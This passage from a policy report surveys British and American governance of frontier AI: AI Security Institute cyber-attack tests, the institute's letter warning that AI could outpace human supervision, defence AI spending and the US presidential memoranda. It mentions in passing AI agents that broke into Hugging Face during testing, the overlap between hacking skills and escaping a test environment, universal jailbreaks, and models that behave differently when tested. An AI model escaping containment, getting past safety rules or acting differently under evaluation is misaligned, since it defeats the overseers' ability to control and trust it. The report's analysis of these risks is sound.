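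probability of finishing = p³²

A model with a 90 per cent chance of completing each step would finish only about 3 per cent of its attempts. Finishing three attempts in ten requires a success rate of about 96.3 per cent at each step, and finishing six in ten requires about 98.4 per cent. The doubling of the headline score could therefore reflect a gain of only about two percentage points in reliability at each step. These figures are only illustrative, because real steps differ in difficulty and a model can often retry one. But they suggest that long attacks can remain out of reach for years while models improve steadily, and then come within reach over a few months.

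Ten attempts is also a small sample. If the April and May versions were equally able, and succeeded nine times in twenty attempts between them, the May version would outperform the April one by at least this much nearly one time in five by luck alone. These results therefore only suggest that the May version was better. They are much stronger evidence that a model can complete the exercise at all, because luck is a poor explanation for three complete runs through 32 steps.

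A defender may care less about the chance that a given attempt succeeds than about the chance that at least one does. If each attempt has a three in ten chance of success, an attacker who can try three times has about a 66 per cent chance of getting through at least once. At six in ten, the chance is about 94 per cent. These figures assume that nobody notices the failed attempts, though somebody might on a well-run network.

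The institute cautioned that it had run the tests in controlled conditions, told the model explicitly what to do and given it the access it needed, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. The results are therefore evidence of the model's capability, but they reveal hardly anything about its disposition, meaning whether it would attack a network unasked. The government's 2023 discussion paper set both as conditions for a dangerous loss of control. The institute also found that the model did better with more computing power, so the scores may understate what an attacker with more money or time could do with it.

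The gap between April and May raises a general problem with testing. In *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that the institute had first reviewed an early version of Mythos Preview that was substantially weaker than the later one. A risk assessment applies to the version tested. If the developer keeps improving the model after handing it over, the government may have a reassuring report about a version no longer in use.

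### One result, two uses

Officials can use the same score to assess the risk of misuse and the difficulty of containing a model. If a model can take over a simulated company network unaided, people without much skill might use it to attack real ones, so the developer needs strong safeguards before a wide release. The score is also relevant to containment because the skills needed to break into a network overlap with those an agent would need to get out of its test environment. The Hugging Face break-in three months later made that overlap hard to dismiss.

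The other use is cyber defence, where officials want to know how long everyone else has to prepare. The week the institute's findings came out, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), an open letter from the technology secretary and the security minister to business leaders, warned that new models were becoming capable of work that had required rare expertise. It called on company boards to take up cyber security themselves and not leave it to their technicians alone. The institute meanwhile worked with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on cyber defence, on how defenders could use frontier models.

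A risk assessor has reason to restrict access to the model, but a defender would like hospitals, banks and software companies to have it early so that they can find their weaknesses before an attacker with a similar model does. A natural compromise is to give selected defenders access first, though someone must decide which organisations to include.

It is hard to tell how much the April warning achieved. In November 2026 a cyber attack forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take some services offline. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, told MPs that the attack's speed and nature indicated the use of AI tools, though investigators had not established who was responsible. He also said the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards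 as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. The count is weaker evidence than the attack itself, because reports can rise when people have learned to look for such attacks.

### Access by consent

In February 2025 Kyle told Parliament that the institute would test models "wherever they come from, open or closed". His statement, reproduced on the parliamentary business website Parallel Parliament (2025), does not mention a large practical difference between the two. Anyone can download an open model and inspect its inner workings, but a closed model stays on its developer's computers, so the institute can examine it only if the developer agrees.

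In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. Ed Davey, the leader of the Liberal Democrats, raised the report in the House of Commons. According to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, Prime Minister Burnham replied that AI posed risks to national security but "could be the source of solutions to keeping us safer". His reply did not address how Britain would get the model.

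The White House had restricted the model but reversed the restriction by October. The interruption was short and may have done little practical harm, but it showed that the institute needs permission from both the company and, in effect, the American government. A dispute in Washington could therefore end British access even if ministers had a perfect relationship with Anthropic. There were signs of this in May, when Mowshowitz wrote that the US Commerce Department was deciding who could have access to the most powerful model in the world, while American intelligence agencies fought it for control of the decision.

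The benefits of a British law are less certain than its supporters tend to assume. Parliament could make access for the institute a condition of selling a model in the United Kingdom. A company might comply or delay its British release, and it would have little choice but to delay if American law or policy forbade it to share the model. Engineers may also be franker about a model's faults with a research partner than with a regulator that can fine their employer, so companies would have reason to become more guarded if the institute took on the role that LabourList proposed for it.

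The case for a law is that voluntary access is weakest when a developer fears that a finding would delay an expensive launch. After the Hugging Face incident, a parliamentary committee asked ministers in a published letter what reporting requirements applied to such incidents, how confident ministers were in developers' testing, and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. Jonathan Berry, a former AI minister, had already called for binding global rules requiring the most powerful models to undergo tests and have off switches.

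Even full access before release would miss some of the danger. According to Inc. Russia, companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some. A model that helps to build its successor can do its most important work in that period. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were also still being tested at the time and were not on sale. In October 2026 the institute published non-binding technical guidance on the gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate frontier models (Daws, 2026, *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*).

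### The letter of November 2026

For its first two years or so, the institute kept away from policy. When it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* stressed that the report was "not intended to make policy recommendations". According to the report, models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks had risen from under 9 per cent in 2023 to around 50 per cent, and the length of some cyber tasks they could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. The institute's testers had found a way round the safeguards of every system they examined. The safeguards were improving, though. The time needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting past a model's safety rules, had risen from minutes to several hours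 between one generation of models and the next.

Eleven months later, the directors gave the prime minister their own judgement. The four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), dated 29 November, set out the growing risks, and the government published it the next day.

Burnham read the central sentence to MPs. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the directors called themselves "highly uncertain", but believed that AI could outpace people's ability to supervise it unless something changed, and that serious harm might follow. The sentence gives no probability or date and does not mention extinction. It would be wrong to report it as a prediction that people will lose control of AI.

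The directors were more definite about the present. In another passage quoted by The Straits Times, they wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is "no reliable evidence" that they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. The techniques may still work, but the directors' claim is hard to dispute because nobody can test them on systems that do not exist yet. The claim does shift the burden of proof to developers who want to train much stronger models, since they can no longer rely only on the safety record of weaker ones.

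The directors wrote when they did because AI had taken over so much of the work of AI research. They thought the prospect of recursive self-improvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". According to Inc. Russia's summary, AI played a substantial part in more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's research work, and the agents that OpenAI's researchers used in September would have cost about twice as much as the researchers' own pay, excluding share awards, at the prices outside customers pay. The OpenAI comparison shows how heavily the company relies on its agents, but it is a poor guide to what they contribute, because the company's own costs are presumably lower than its list prices and an expensive run can still produce nothing useful.

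The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, a companion paper published the same day, warned that faster progress could leave too little time to test models and develop safeguards. Suppose a thorough evaluation takes three months. If developers produce a new generation of models once a year, testers have nine months to act on what they find before the next one arrives. If a new generation comes every two months, a stronger model replaces the one under test before the evaluation ends. Safeguards would fall behind in the same way, even if no single generation were more dangerous than expected.

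The institute arguably has an interest in raising alarm, since public concern about AI brings it money and influence, and this is a reason for outsiders to check its reasoning. But its directors stated how unsure they were and proposed a modest step: draft voluntary standards for monitoring frontier models, for openness about automated research and for managing risk. Developers currently decide for themselves how much danger is acceptable, and outsiders often cannot check whether they keep to their own limits.

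### The Prime Minister's response

Burnham took the letter to the Liaison Committee, which brings together the chairs of the House of Commons select committees, on 30 November. He had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days earlier. He told the committee that the world was approaching a "tipping point", and later set out his position in writing in *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (Burnham, 2026). He also said he did not want to be alarmist and that the picture was not "all doom".

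At home, Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. This gives AI more weight in government than it has had before. He had already given his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the Cabinet table. The committee is meant to unlock the opportunities of AI "while managing it safely", according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Ministers gave the Office for AI much the same two tasks.

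The November Budget added £500 million to the £200 million from the last spending review to pay for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. 10 Downing Street gave no figure for the institute's share. Most of the money could go to protecting public services from hackers, which would be worth doing but would add little to knowledge about loss of control over AI.

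Abroad, Burnham proposed four "guardrails":

- Human control. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Openness. Developers tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent checks. Outside experts can examine whether developers are managing those risks.
- Public benefit. AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

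Human control is the guardrail that deals directly with the long-term risk, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee it for much stronger systems. Openness and independent checks are possible today. Britain could write both into its own law, but the only bill Burnham promised alongside them was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require essential services and data centres to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Instead of legislating for AI developers, he asked them to be transparent and offered the institute's help with testing. None of the four guardrails mentions military AI, although the first could in principle apply to weapons as well as chatbots.

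Burnham wants the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to adopt the guardrails as a "Manchester Compact". Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and the group's leaders are due to meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November that year. The G20 has the advantage of including both the United States and China, but it works by consensus, so a single reluctant member can water down a text. Donald Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". G20 declarations are also not legally binding.

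Amodei may be an easier partner, although his company cannot sign the compact for its government. In an essay that November, he set out principles for legislation that included audits, independent evaluators and measures to manage the pace of development.

The timetable is also a problem. The institute warned that automated research could speed up progress substantially as early as 2027, so the leaders might meet to agree on human control after they most needed an agreement. Burnham conceded to MPs that the world could not wait until then. The only part of his international plan with an earlier date is the institute's draft standards, which he promised for discussion before the G20 meeting in Miami.

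## The British defence ministry: from existential risk to transformative AI

The 2021 national strategy left it to the Ministry of Defence to explain how the armed forces would develop and use AI. The ministry did so in its *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (June 2022), which commits it to considering "extreme and even existential risks". By June 2026 the ministry's language had changed. Its investment plan of that month sets money aside for "preparedness for Transformational AI", and under that heading it mainly describes buying and using AI.

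### The promise of 2022

The phrase about existential risk appears in the strategy's executive summary and again in section 5.3, on future security policy. There the ministry promised to keep a broad view of threats and to adapt its risk management to the uncertainty. It did not explain what an existential risk from AI might be. It then discussed dangers including disinformation that paralyses national decision-making, semiconductor shortages, and AI that encourages nuclear powers to escalate at machine speed.

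The ministry came closer to discussing loss of control a few pages earlier, when it warned that reducing human involvement in military operations, or even human control over them, could create spirals of violence. Such spirals could occur in a war fought by many fast machines, even if each machine did what its designers intended.

The mention of existential risk is hard to reconcile with the Ministry of Defence's statement, in the same chapter, that AI "is not itself a threat" because it is an enabling technology. Ben Wallace, then defence secretary, similarly located the threat in adversaries' use of AI in his foreword. The most likely reading is that the ministry had in mind a catastrophic war that AI makes more probable, and gave little thought to a system that escapes its operators' control.

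The ministry promised that "human political control" of Britain's nuclear weapons will remain, whatever use the country makes of AI in its strategic systems. This falls short of *Future Proof*'s call to exclude AI from nuclear command completely. Under the ministry's wording, AI could still help to detect an apparent attack or advise on the response, as long as a politician makes the decision.

The ministry made nobody specifically responsible for acting on the sentence about existential risk. It gave itself a supporting role on the strategic implications of AI, supplying wargames, scenarios and intelligence to the National Science and Technology Council and the Office for Science and Technology Strategy, both outside the ministry. Inside defence, it stated that there was "no single overall owner" for AI. A Defence AI and Autonomy Unit would set policy, and a new Defence AI Centre would deal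 with research and technical questions. The ministry's second permanent secretary, a senior civil servant, and the vice-chief of the defence staff would jointly oversee the strategy and review it every year. Any of them could have taken up extreme risks, but the section on leadership does not include this among their duties. Three years later, by contrast, the US Congress ordered a committee to be set up so that the Pentagon would consider AGI.

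The ministry was much more specific about adoption. One of its four objectives was to "adopt and exploit AI at pace and scale", and every command had six months to respond to the strategy. More than 200 AI research programmes were already under way. The ministry described a May 2021 exercise as an early success. Soldiers had used software to analyse terrain and other data, and the ministry reported that the software greatly reduced planning time and produced results at least as good as the human team's.

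The ministry ruled out a "race to the bottom" and predicted that some systems would malfunction, especially if armed forces compromised on safety in the rush to field them. But it also wanted an organisation "prepared to tolerate increased risk", and it described its immediate challenge with allies as ensuring that ethical questions and related processes did not impede legitimate development. The document set several deadlines for adopting AI but none for studying existential risk.

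### The panel that outside researchers wanted

Some of the researchers who had commented on drafts responded within about a week. They came from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, the Centre for the Governance of AI, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which had published *Future Proof*. In *The UK Defence AI Strategy*, Whittlestone, Cooke and colleagues welcomed the sentence on existential risk. They were particularly pleased that the ministry recognised that its own use of AI could be dangerous, since armed forces tend to look for risk in what their adversaries do.

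Whittlestone and colleagues' main doubt was about pace. The ministry had promised new testing methods, but it also said repeatedly that its existing safety rules would apply to AI. The researchers thought those rules would often be insufficient. A system that goes on learning in the field may stop behaving as it did in testing, so certifying it before deployment gives less assurance than certifying a simple statistical model whose parameters stay fixed after training. They asked the ministry to specify in advance some circumstances in which it would not use AI.

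They also proposed that the ministry adopt the "three lines" model, which Ord had recommended for the whole of government and in which separate people manage, oversee and independently check each risk. Their other organisational proposal was an advisory panel on extreme risks from AI in defence, made up of specialists in such risks and in policy foresight. They argued that spotting a catastrophe in advance takes different skills from finding a fault in a system already in service. Because they worked at institutes that study extreme risks, they had an interest in the ministry wanting that expertise. Their argument is still sound, because an engineer who certifies drones has no reason to think about how hundreds of them might affect a nuclear crisis.

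It is unclear whether the ministry ever created the panel. The ministry already had an AI Ethics Advisory Panel, set up in 2021, which it says has no decision-making authority. That panel had met ten times by October 2025 and dealt with principles, draft policies and case studies.

A closer match came in June 2026, when the government announced an AI Expert Advisory Group for defence. According to *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline*, the group builds on the ethics panel and will include technical, "frontier", ethical and operational experts. The frontier experts may well raise extreme risks, but the group's stated purpose is to keep the ministry's approach in place as it "builds and scales" its use of AI, not to ask whether some uses could end in catastrophe.

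### What the rules on responsible AI cover

*JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) is a directive that turns the Ministry of Defence's ethical principles into instructions. A Joint Service Publication (JSP) is a rulebook that applies across the armed forces and the ministry. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, the directive requires military AI to comply with the law and with five principles: human centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. The directive covers the whole life of a system and includes requirements on safety, security and assurance (gathering evidence that a system can be trusted for its task).

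The second volume, which contains the toolkit for assessing ethical risks, is not available to the public, according to AI Knowledge Tree, a discussion aid made with the ministry's research laboratory.

Each part of defence had to name a responsible AI senior officer to ensure that the directive is followed. By October 2025 this applied to 17 organisations, from the Army and the Royal Navy to the Oil and Pipeline Agency. *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), the Ministry of Defence's report on the officers' first year or so, explains that they set up governance, oversee training and submit an annual statement backed by auditable evidence. They do not test or certify systems or decide on deployment. Local project teams handle most risks and pass the significant ones upwards.

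The Ministry of Defence called the arrangement "formative", which seems fair. More than half the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, while a minority were not yet using AI. The report is about how well each organisation applies the rules, so it "does not address wider impacts of AI adoption".

That limit matters because some failures appear only when systems work together. Suppose one tool recognises vehicles in drone footage, another ranks possible targets and a third plans the strike. Each may pass its own assessment, but if the ranking tool uses a database that is several years out of date, the planner can recommend with high confidence hitting a building that has since changed hands. On a larger scale, two opposing forces could each field systems that work as designed but provoke each other.

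The ministry and the rest of government have looked beyond the single system in a few places:

- Adversaries' conduct. In the UK government's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee*, ministers acknowledged that adversaries might use advanced AI in malign or unsafe ways. They promised to work with allies on norms for military AI and on ways of identifying who had broken them.
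- Attacks on military AI. The Foreign Office commissioned RAND's *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems*, which worked through five scenarios. It found that governments might struggle to tell an ordinary malfunction from a deliberate attack. Where conventional and nuclear command systems share equipment, an attack on one could also hit the other by accident.
- Deterrence. In June 2026 the ministry's leaders promised an assessment of how AI changes the risks and opportunities of deterrence.

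These are real strategic risks, and the RAND study describes a believable route from a software fault to a nuclear crisis. But the Foreign Office funded that study, and the ministry had not yet carried out the deterrence assessment when it announced it. None of the three is about an AI system that resists its operators.

*Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), a Ministry of Defence memo to all staff, makes the promise on deterrence. It also proposes to "explore" how to evaluate any model from any supplier quickly, together with the AI Security Institute, which already works with the ministry's laboratory. This could become the most useful safety measure, because the institute has methods for checking whether a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. It would still mean testing models one at a time.

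### What "preparedness" means in the investment plan

The ministry published its spending plan on 30 June 2026, after a long delay, according to Janes' *UK DIP 2026* (2026). The Ministry of Defence's *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026) covers £298 billion over four years. These are the main sums for AI:

| Item | Sum to 2029/30 | Stated use |
|---|---|---|
| Taskforce RAID | £100 million | Four battlefield problems, including swarms of drones |
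| Project Frontier and "other enablers" | £100 million | "Preparedness for Transformational AI" |
| AI for command on land | £80 million | Faster and better decisions by commanders |
| AI for underwater surveillance | £20 million | Handling large volumes of data |
| Digital Targeting Web | £740 million | Linking sensors, decision-makers and weapons |

The first four items total £300 million, about 0.1 per cent of the whole. The ministry's commitment to AI is larger than this, since much of the money for drones, ships and aircraft will also pay for software.

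In its chapter on AI, the Ministry of Defence describes Project Frontier as the lasting means of providing "decision support applications" at every level of secrecy, and as a programme for harnessing cutting-edge AI. The surrounding paragraphs are about computing power, data and specialist staff. The chapter does not define "transformational AI" or mention extreme risks. Although the term resembles "transformative AI", the ministry does not present the £100 million as funding for work on how systems as disruptive as the industrial revolution would affect deterrence, or on how to keep them under control.

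*Programme Frontier*, a Ministry of Defence procurement notice, told companies that the programme aims at "enduring warfighter advantage" and will begin with tools that reduce the ministry's own cyber risk. Officials wanted products that could be running on military networks within months. The trade association techUK also puts cyber risk first in *DefTech and the DIP*, its summary for members.

Starting with cyber defence is sensible. Models that can take over a simulated company network already exist, and a ministry that cannot protect its networks from them is badly prepared for anything stronger. The same defences would help against a runaway AI agent, which would have to exploit many of the same weaknesses as a human intruder. Preparedness in this sense means using AI well and being hard to attack. It does not include deciding what Britain would do if an ally's most advanced model got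 out of control, or if a rival announced one that could find every British submarine.

Taskforce RAID, short for Rapid AI Delivery, has a narrower job. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, launched it on 10 June 2026 to get AI into front-line use quickly. It works in bursts of six to nine months on four problems: combining intelligence from many sources, building a picture of the electromagnetic environment, automating military planning, and controlling swarms of uncrewed vehicles. The taskforce reports directly to the Chief of the Defence Staff, and the UK government exempted it from standard financial and procedural controls, which lets it hire and buy faster. Ministers insisted that it would still work within strict assurance processes. In the arrangements the ministry has described, no defence office has comparable freedom to stop a project because of its long-term danger.

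The Digital Targeting Web is the largest item and the most relevant to control. It would connect "sensors" (such as satellites and drones) to "deciders" and then to "effectors" (weapons or cyber attacks), so that any suitable weapon could strike a target detected by any sensor. According to techUK, the £740 million is in addition to £1 billion the government had already agreed.

Before the plan came out, City AM's *MoD looks to hire AI chief on £185,000* reported that researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, doubted whether the project's objectives were clear enough. The vagueness is a safety problem as well as a managerial one. The government's own 2023 paper on frontier AI listed control over military systems among the things that could make a loss of control over AI catastrophic. How far the web gives AI such control depends on how much of the decision-making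 AI does, which the ministry has not specified in its account of the project.

### The ministry's case for speed

Air Chief Marshal Sir Richard Knighton (2026), the professional head of the armed forces, made the fullest public argument for moving quickly in *Chief of Defence Staff Speech at London Tech Week*. He argued that war is competitive to the death and that the side that adopts technology faster will win.

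As evidence of AI's rapid progress, he cited Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions on which the best score had risen from about 9 per cent in January 2025 to almost 60 per cent. He added that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every four or five months. To show AI's military value, he pointed to the American campaign in Iran, where tools such as Anthropic's Claude had helped identify targets faster. He also suggested that, with such a tool, Russia might have found in time the air defences that Ukraine moved and hid just before the 2022 invasion.

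The exam scores show that models are improving fast, but not that they help an army win. The Ukrainian example is better because it identifies a mechanism, which is that the defender survived by moving faster than the attacker could update its list of targets. It is still a guess, since Russia would also have needed fresh imagery and weapons ready to fire. Knighton's argument about future progress was the one he needed least. He said that today's models could already transform warfare even if development stopped, and that British use of them was still small and partly experimental. Both points support faster adoption without any assumption about AGI.

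Knighton touched on the long-term danger, admitting that he was "perhaps swayed by the AI doomsters" and secretly hoped progress would run into limits. He then set aside the debate about predictions. This is understandable in a speech to software companies about equipment for soldiers, but an institution that keeps doing this can acknowledge a risk for years without assigning anyone to study it.

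His rule for weighing risks was that "the greater the opportunity, the greater the risks we should be prepared to run". This is sensible for ordinary projects, because a failed planning tool wastes some money and can be withdrawn. It works less well when the loss could be permanent. A gamble with a large prize and a small chance of irreversible disaster can look attractive each time and still be a bad policy if a government takes it repeatedly.

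Knighton said that people would remain accountable for every decision about lethal force and that human involvement would be appropriate to the context. Such accountability means that someone answers for each strike, but it does not specify how long that person must spend examining the target.

### The critics' case on oversight

Andy Burnham's government has continued this approach since July. In August it gained access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, which lets Britain train military AI on battlefield data, and in September it announced a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026), an article in the online defence magazine War on the Rocks, accepts that AI brings real advantages in war. It argues that rapid investment without mandatory testing and openness about how the forces use AI could undermine the security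 it is meant to provide.

Much of the evidence concerns human review of targets. Officers in Gaza reported spending about 20 seconds on each target that an algorithm had identified. In Iran, an American strike hit a school, allegedly because the data was out of date. An algorithm reportedly picked the target and the people checking it missed the error. Knighton held up the Iran campaign as a model of speed, but it is also the critics' leading example of the harm that speed can cause.

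An invented example shows the pressure on reviewers. If software proposes 100 targets an hour, one officer can review them all at 20 seconds each, with time to spare. At ten minutes each, the work would take 17 officers. A force that bought the software to save time and staff will be tempted by the shorter review, and in both cases it can truthfully say that a human approved every strike.

The critics' evidence comes from other countries' wars, and some of it consists of allegations that those countries deny. It does not show that British officers review targets carelessly or that the ministry's rules would have allowed the strike on the school. War on the Rocks also concedes that guardrails may put an armed force at a disadvantage against an enemy that has none. The evidence does establish that having a person in the loop is a weak safeguard unless someone specifies how much time and information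 that person gets.

The two sides may disagree less than they appear to. In its report on responsible AI, the Ministry of Defence argued that clear rules speed up adoption because project teams and suppliers then know what they have to prove. Industry also wants more clarity. In its submission to the Strategic Defence Review, techUK complained that British defence lacked a "single, recognised authority" for AI assurance. The ministry had likewise said in 2022 that nobody owned AI as a whole. Stronger oversight of this kind would probably not slow the armed forces much, but the two sides do disagree about longer reviews of individual targets, which certainly would.

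Dependence on American models is also a worry, because the armed forces could lose a tool in the middle of an operation. The ministry's leaders listed working with the US government on access to American frontier models among their actions for 2026, and War on the Rocks reports anxiety in Westminster about an American "kill switch". Britain had a mild version of this problem in September, when the AI Security Institute could not get access to Anthropic's latest model for testing. Losing access would do much more harm to a headquarters that had cut its planning staff because software did their work.

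## The United States' national security memoranda and its testing centre

Britain's access to frontier models depends on American companies and, in part, on American policy. Presidents have made much of that policy by memorandum, a written order to government departments that needs no vote in Congress. Joe Biden signed one on AI and national security on 24 October 2024, and Donald Trump signed another on 5 June 2026.

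Both presidents wanted the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI quickly. They differed on who should test frontier models, which uses to prohibit, and how to treat AI that acts dangerously on its own. Neither memorandum mentions AGI or existential risk. Under both presidents, a small office in the Commerce Department, which has had three names in three years, has tested unreleased models for dangerous abilities. It has never had the power to require developers to submit them.

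### When Congress asked about extinction

Congress had asked about existential risk before either president wrote his memorandum. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, part of that year's defence authorisation, defines existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. Congress told the Department of Homeland Security and the federal disaster agency, FEMA, to report on such risks within a year and then once a decade. It asked for experts' estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, with separate figures for likelihood and consequences. The reports were to cover threats ranging from asteroids to accidents and attacks involving emerging technologies.

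RAND did the analysis in its *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis and colleagues, 2024), which covers AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, supervolcanoes, and asteroids and comets. For each hazard, the researchers reviewed published work to assess how likely it was, how much harm it could do, what drove it and how it might change over the next decade.

The method works well for asteroids, because astronomers can count them and calculate their orbits, but poorly for AI, which has no record of catastrophes to count. RAND treated AI largely as something that could worsen other disasters, including nuclear war and pandemics, though it also considered that people might lose power to AI systems. It regarded the likelihood as highly uncertain, which is a fair reading of the evidence but leaves officials with the same ranking problem as Britain's risk register. RAND recommended more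 research to reduce the uncertainty, and planning that allows for what remains.

The assessment has had little visible effect on presidential AI policy. Biden signed his memorandum six days before RAND published it, and Trump's memorandum does not mention the assessment or the Act. The timetable is also badly suited to AI. Congress asked officials to look 30 years ahead, but the next report is not due until the 2030s, when a 2024 judgement about AI will be of little use.

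### Biden's memorandum of October 2024

Biden set out his orders in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25. According to Stars and Stripes (2024), his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called it the country's "first-ever strategy" for using AI and managing its risks in national security.

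Biden warned that the country could lose ground to competitors if it did not act with "responsible speed" to adopt AI. He gave the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence 30 days to set up a working group on buying AI, with instructions to make purchases faster and open them to less experienced suppliers.

On testing, he made the AI Safety Institute the main contact between the government and AI developers. Within 180 days it was to test at least two frontier models before their release, provided that the developers agreed. The institute had to find out whether a model could:

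- help with cyber attacks
- speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons
- "autonomously carry out malicious behavior"
- automate the development and deployment of other models with such abilities.

The last two were the closest Biden's memorandum came to addressing loss of control. A model that can build further dangerous models would be an early form of recursive self-improvement. Other agencies would do the classified testing, with the National Security Agency (NSA) covering cyber threats and the Energy Department covering nuclear and radiological knowledge. The Energy Department's first results would be due within 30 days of receiving a model.

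To guard against theft, Biden's White House classed model weights as "critical technical artifacts", meaning information that would make a model much cheaper to copy. It required intelligence officials to list the points in the AI supply chain that foreign states could most plausibly disrupt or compromise. It also required officials who screen foreign investment to consider whether a purchase would give a foreign buyer access to these artifacts.

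A companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), lists the nine forbidden uses. Most of the bans protect civil rights. For example, agencies may not use AI to track people solely for exercising their constitutional rights, or to make the final decision on an asylum claim. Two of the bans concern war. Agencies may not use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained supervision, and they may not remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons.

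The word "informing" meant that the American rule required a person both in the chain that brings critical information to the president and in the chain that carries out the order. Britain's defence ministry promised only that political control of its nuclear weapons would remain human, which would allow software to pass a warning straight to a minister.

The category below the nine prohibitions covered "high-impact" uses, which agencies could adopt after a risk assessment, realistic tests and steps to stop staff from trusting the software too much. It included malicious software that lets AI rewrite code without human oversight in ways that could make the software spread by itself. An agency could still use such a tool if it judged that the benefits outweighed the risks. Autonomous weapons stayed under existing Pentagon policy, and Breaking Defense (2024) noted that Biden had placed no significant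 new restrictions on them, although they were the chief concern of many arms control campaigners.

Biden left office 88 days after signing the memorandum, so every task with a deadline of 90 days or more fell to Trump's administration, including the two model tests and the institute's first annual report to the president. Trump repealed Biden's 2023 executive order on AI within hours of taking office, but left the memorandum in place for another sixteen months.

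### The AI Action Plan of July 2025

Trump's AI strategy, *America's AI Action Plan*, came out in July 2025. Its three parts cover speeding up innovation, building data centres and power supply, and leading in international diplomacy and security.

The plan warns that frontier models, the most powerful AI systems, may soon create new national security risks in cyber attacks and in the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The Commerce Department's testing centre would lead in evaluating these models, together with their developers, and would also look for hidden weaknesses in foreign models. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, the plan tells regulators to explore how they could use evaluations when applying existing law to AI.

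The plan also recommends research that bears more directly on control. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would lead a programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control and resistance to attack. The plan says this is needed because developers cannot fully explain why a frontier model produces a given output, which makes such models hard to use where lives are at stake. The stated purpose is to make advanced AI usable in defence, but the research could still help prevent a loss of control, since a model that is predictable enough to use in battle would be easier to supervise in a laboratory too.

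The dangers the plan describes come from people who misuse AI and from foreign rivals. It leaves out AGI, superintelligence and extinction. It also has no scenario in which an American company loses control of its own model, so it assigns no office to respond to such a loss.

As a result of one of the plan's recommendations, the government's AI Safety Consortium, a group of about 280 companies, universities and other organisations, became the "Artificial Intelligence Consortium", according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. Its six working groups still covered chemical and biological security, among other subjects. The practical loss is hard to judge because the consortium had never published records of its meetings or accomplishments.

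### What Trump's memorandum changed

In section 3(f), the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) "rescinds and replaces" Biden's memorandum, along with "associated guidance". It does not name the framework of forbidden uses, but Biden's officials wrote that framework to carry out his memorandum, so the framework almost certainly lapsed too. Trump gave officials 90 days, until 3 September, to issue a new policy on AI in national security systems and a classified annex.

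| Subject | Biden, October 2024 | Trump, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Act with "responsible speed" and simplify purchasing | Provide frontier models "without delay", from several suppliers |
| Testing before public release | A civilian institute tests models if developers agree | No order in the memorandum |
| Testing for government use | Each agency tests its own high-impact uses | The NSA, under the defence secretary, and the intelligence director propose standard methods |
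| Forbidden uses | Nine, listed in public | Censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance |
| Nuclear decisions | Keep a human in the loop | No public clause |
| Theft of models | Intelligence reviews and investment screening | Security partnerships with willing companies |
| AI that acts on its own | Test for malicious autonomy and for models that build dangerous models | Government systems must be "steerable, and controllable"; update the policy on autonomous weapons |

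*Speed Over Caution*, a 2026 article in Small Wars Journal, describes the change as a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. This slightly exaggerates the contrast, since Biden had also wanted faster purchasing, more computing power and more technical staff. The larger changes are in the safeguards.

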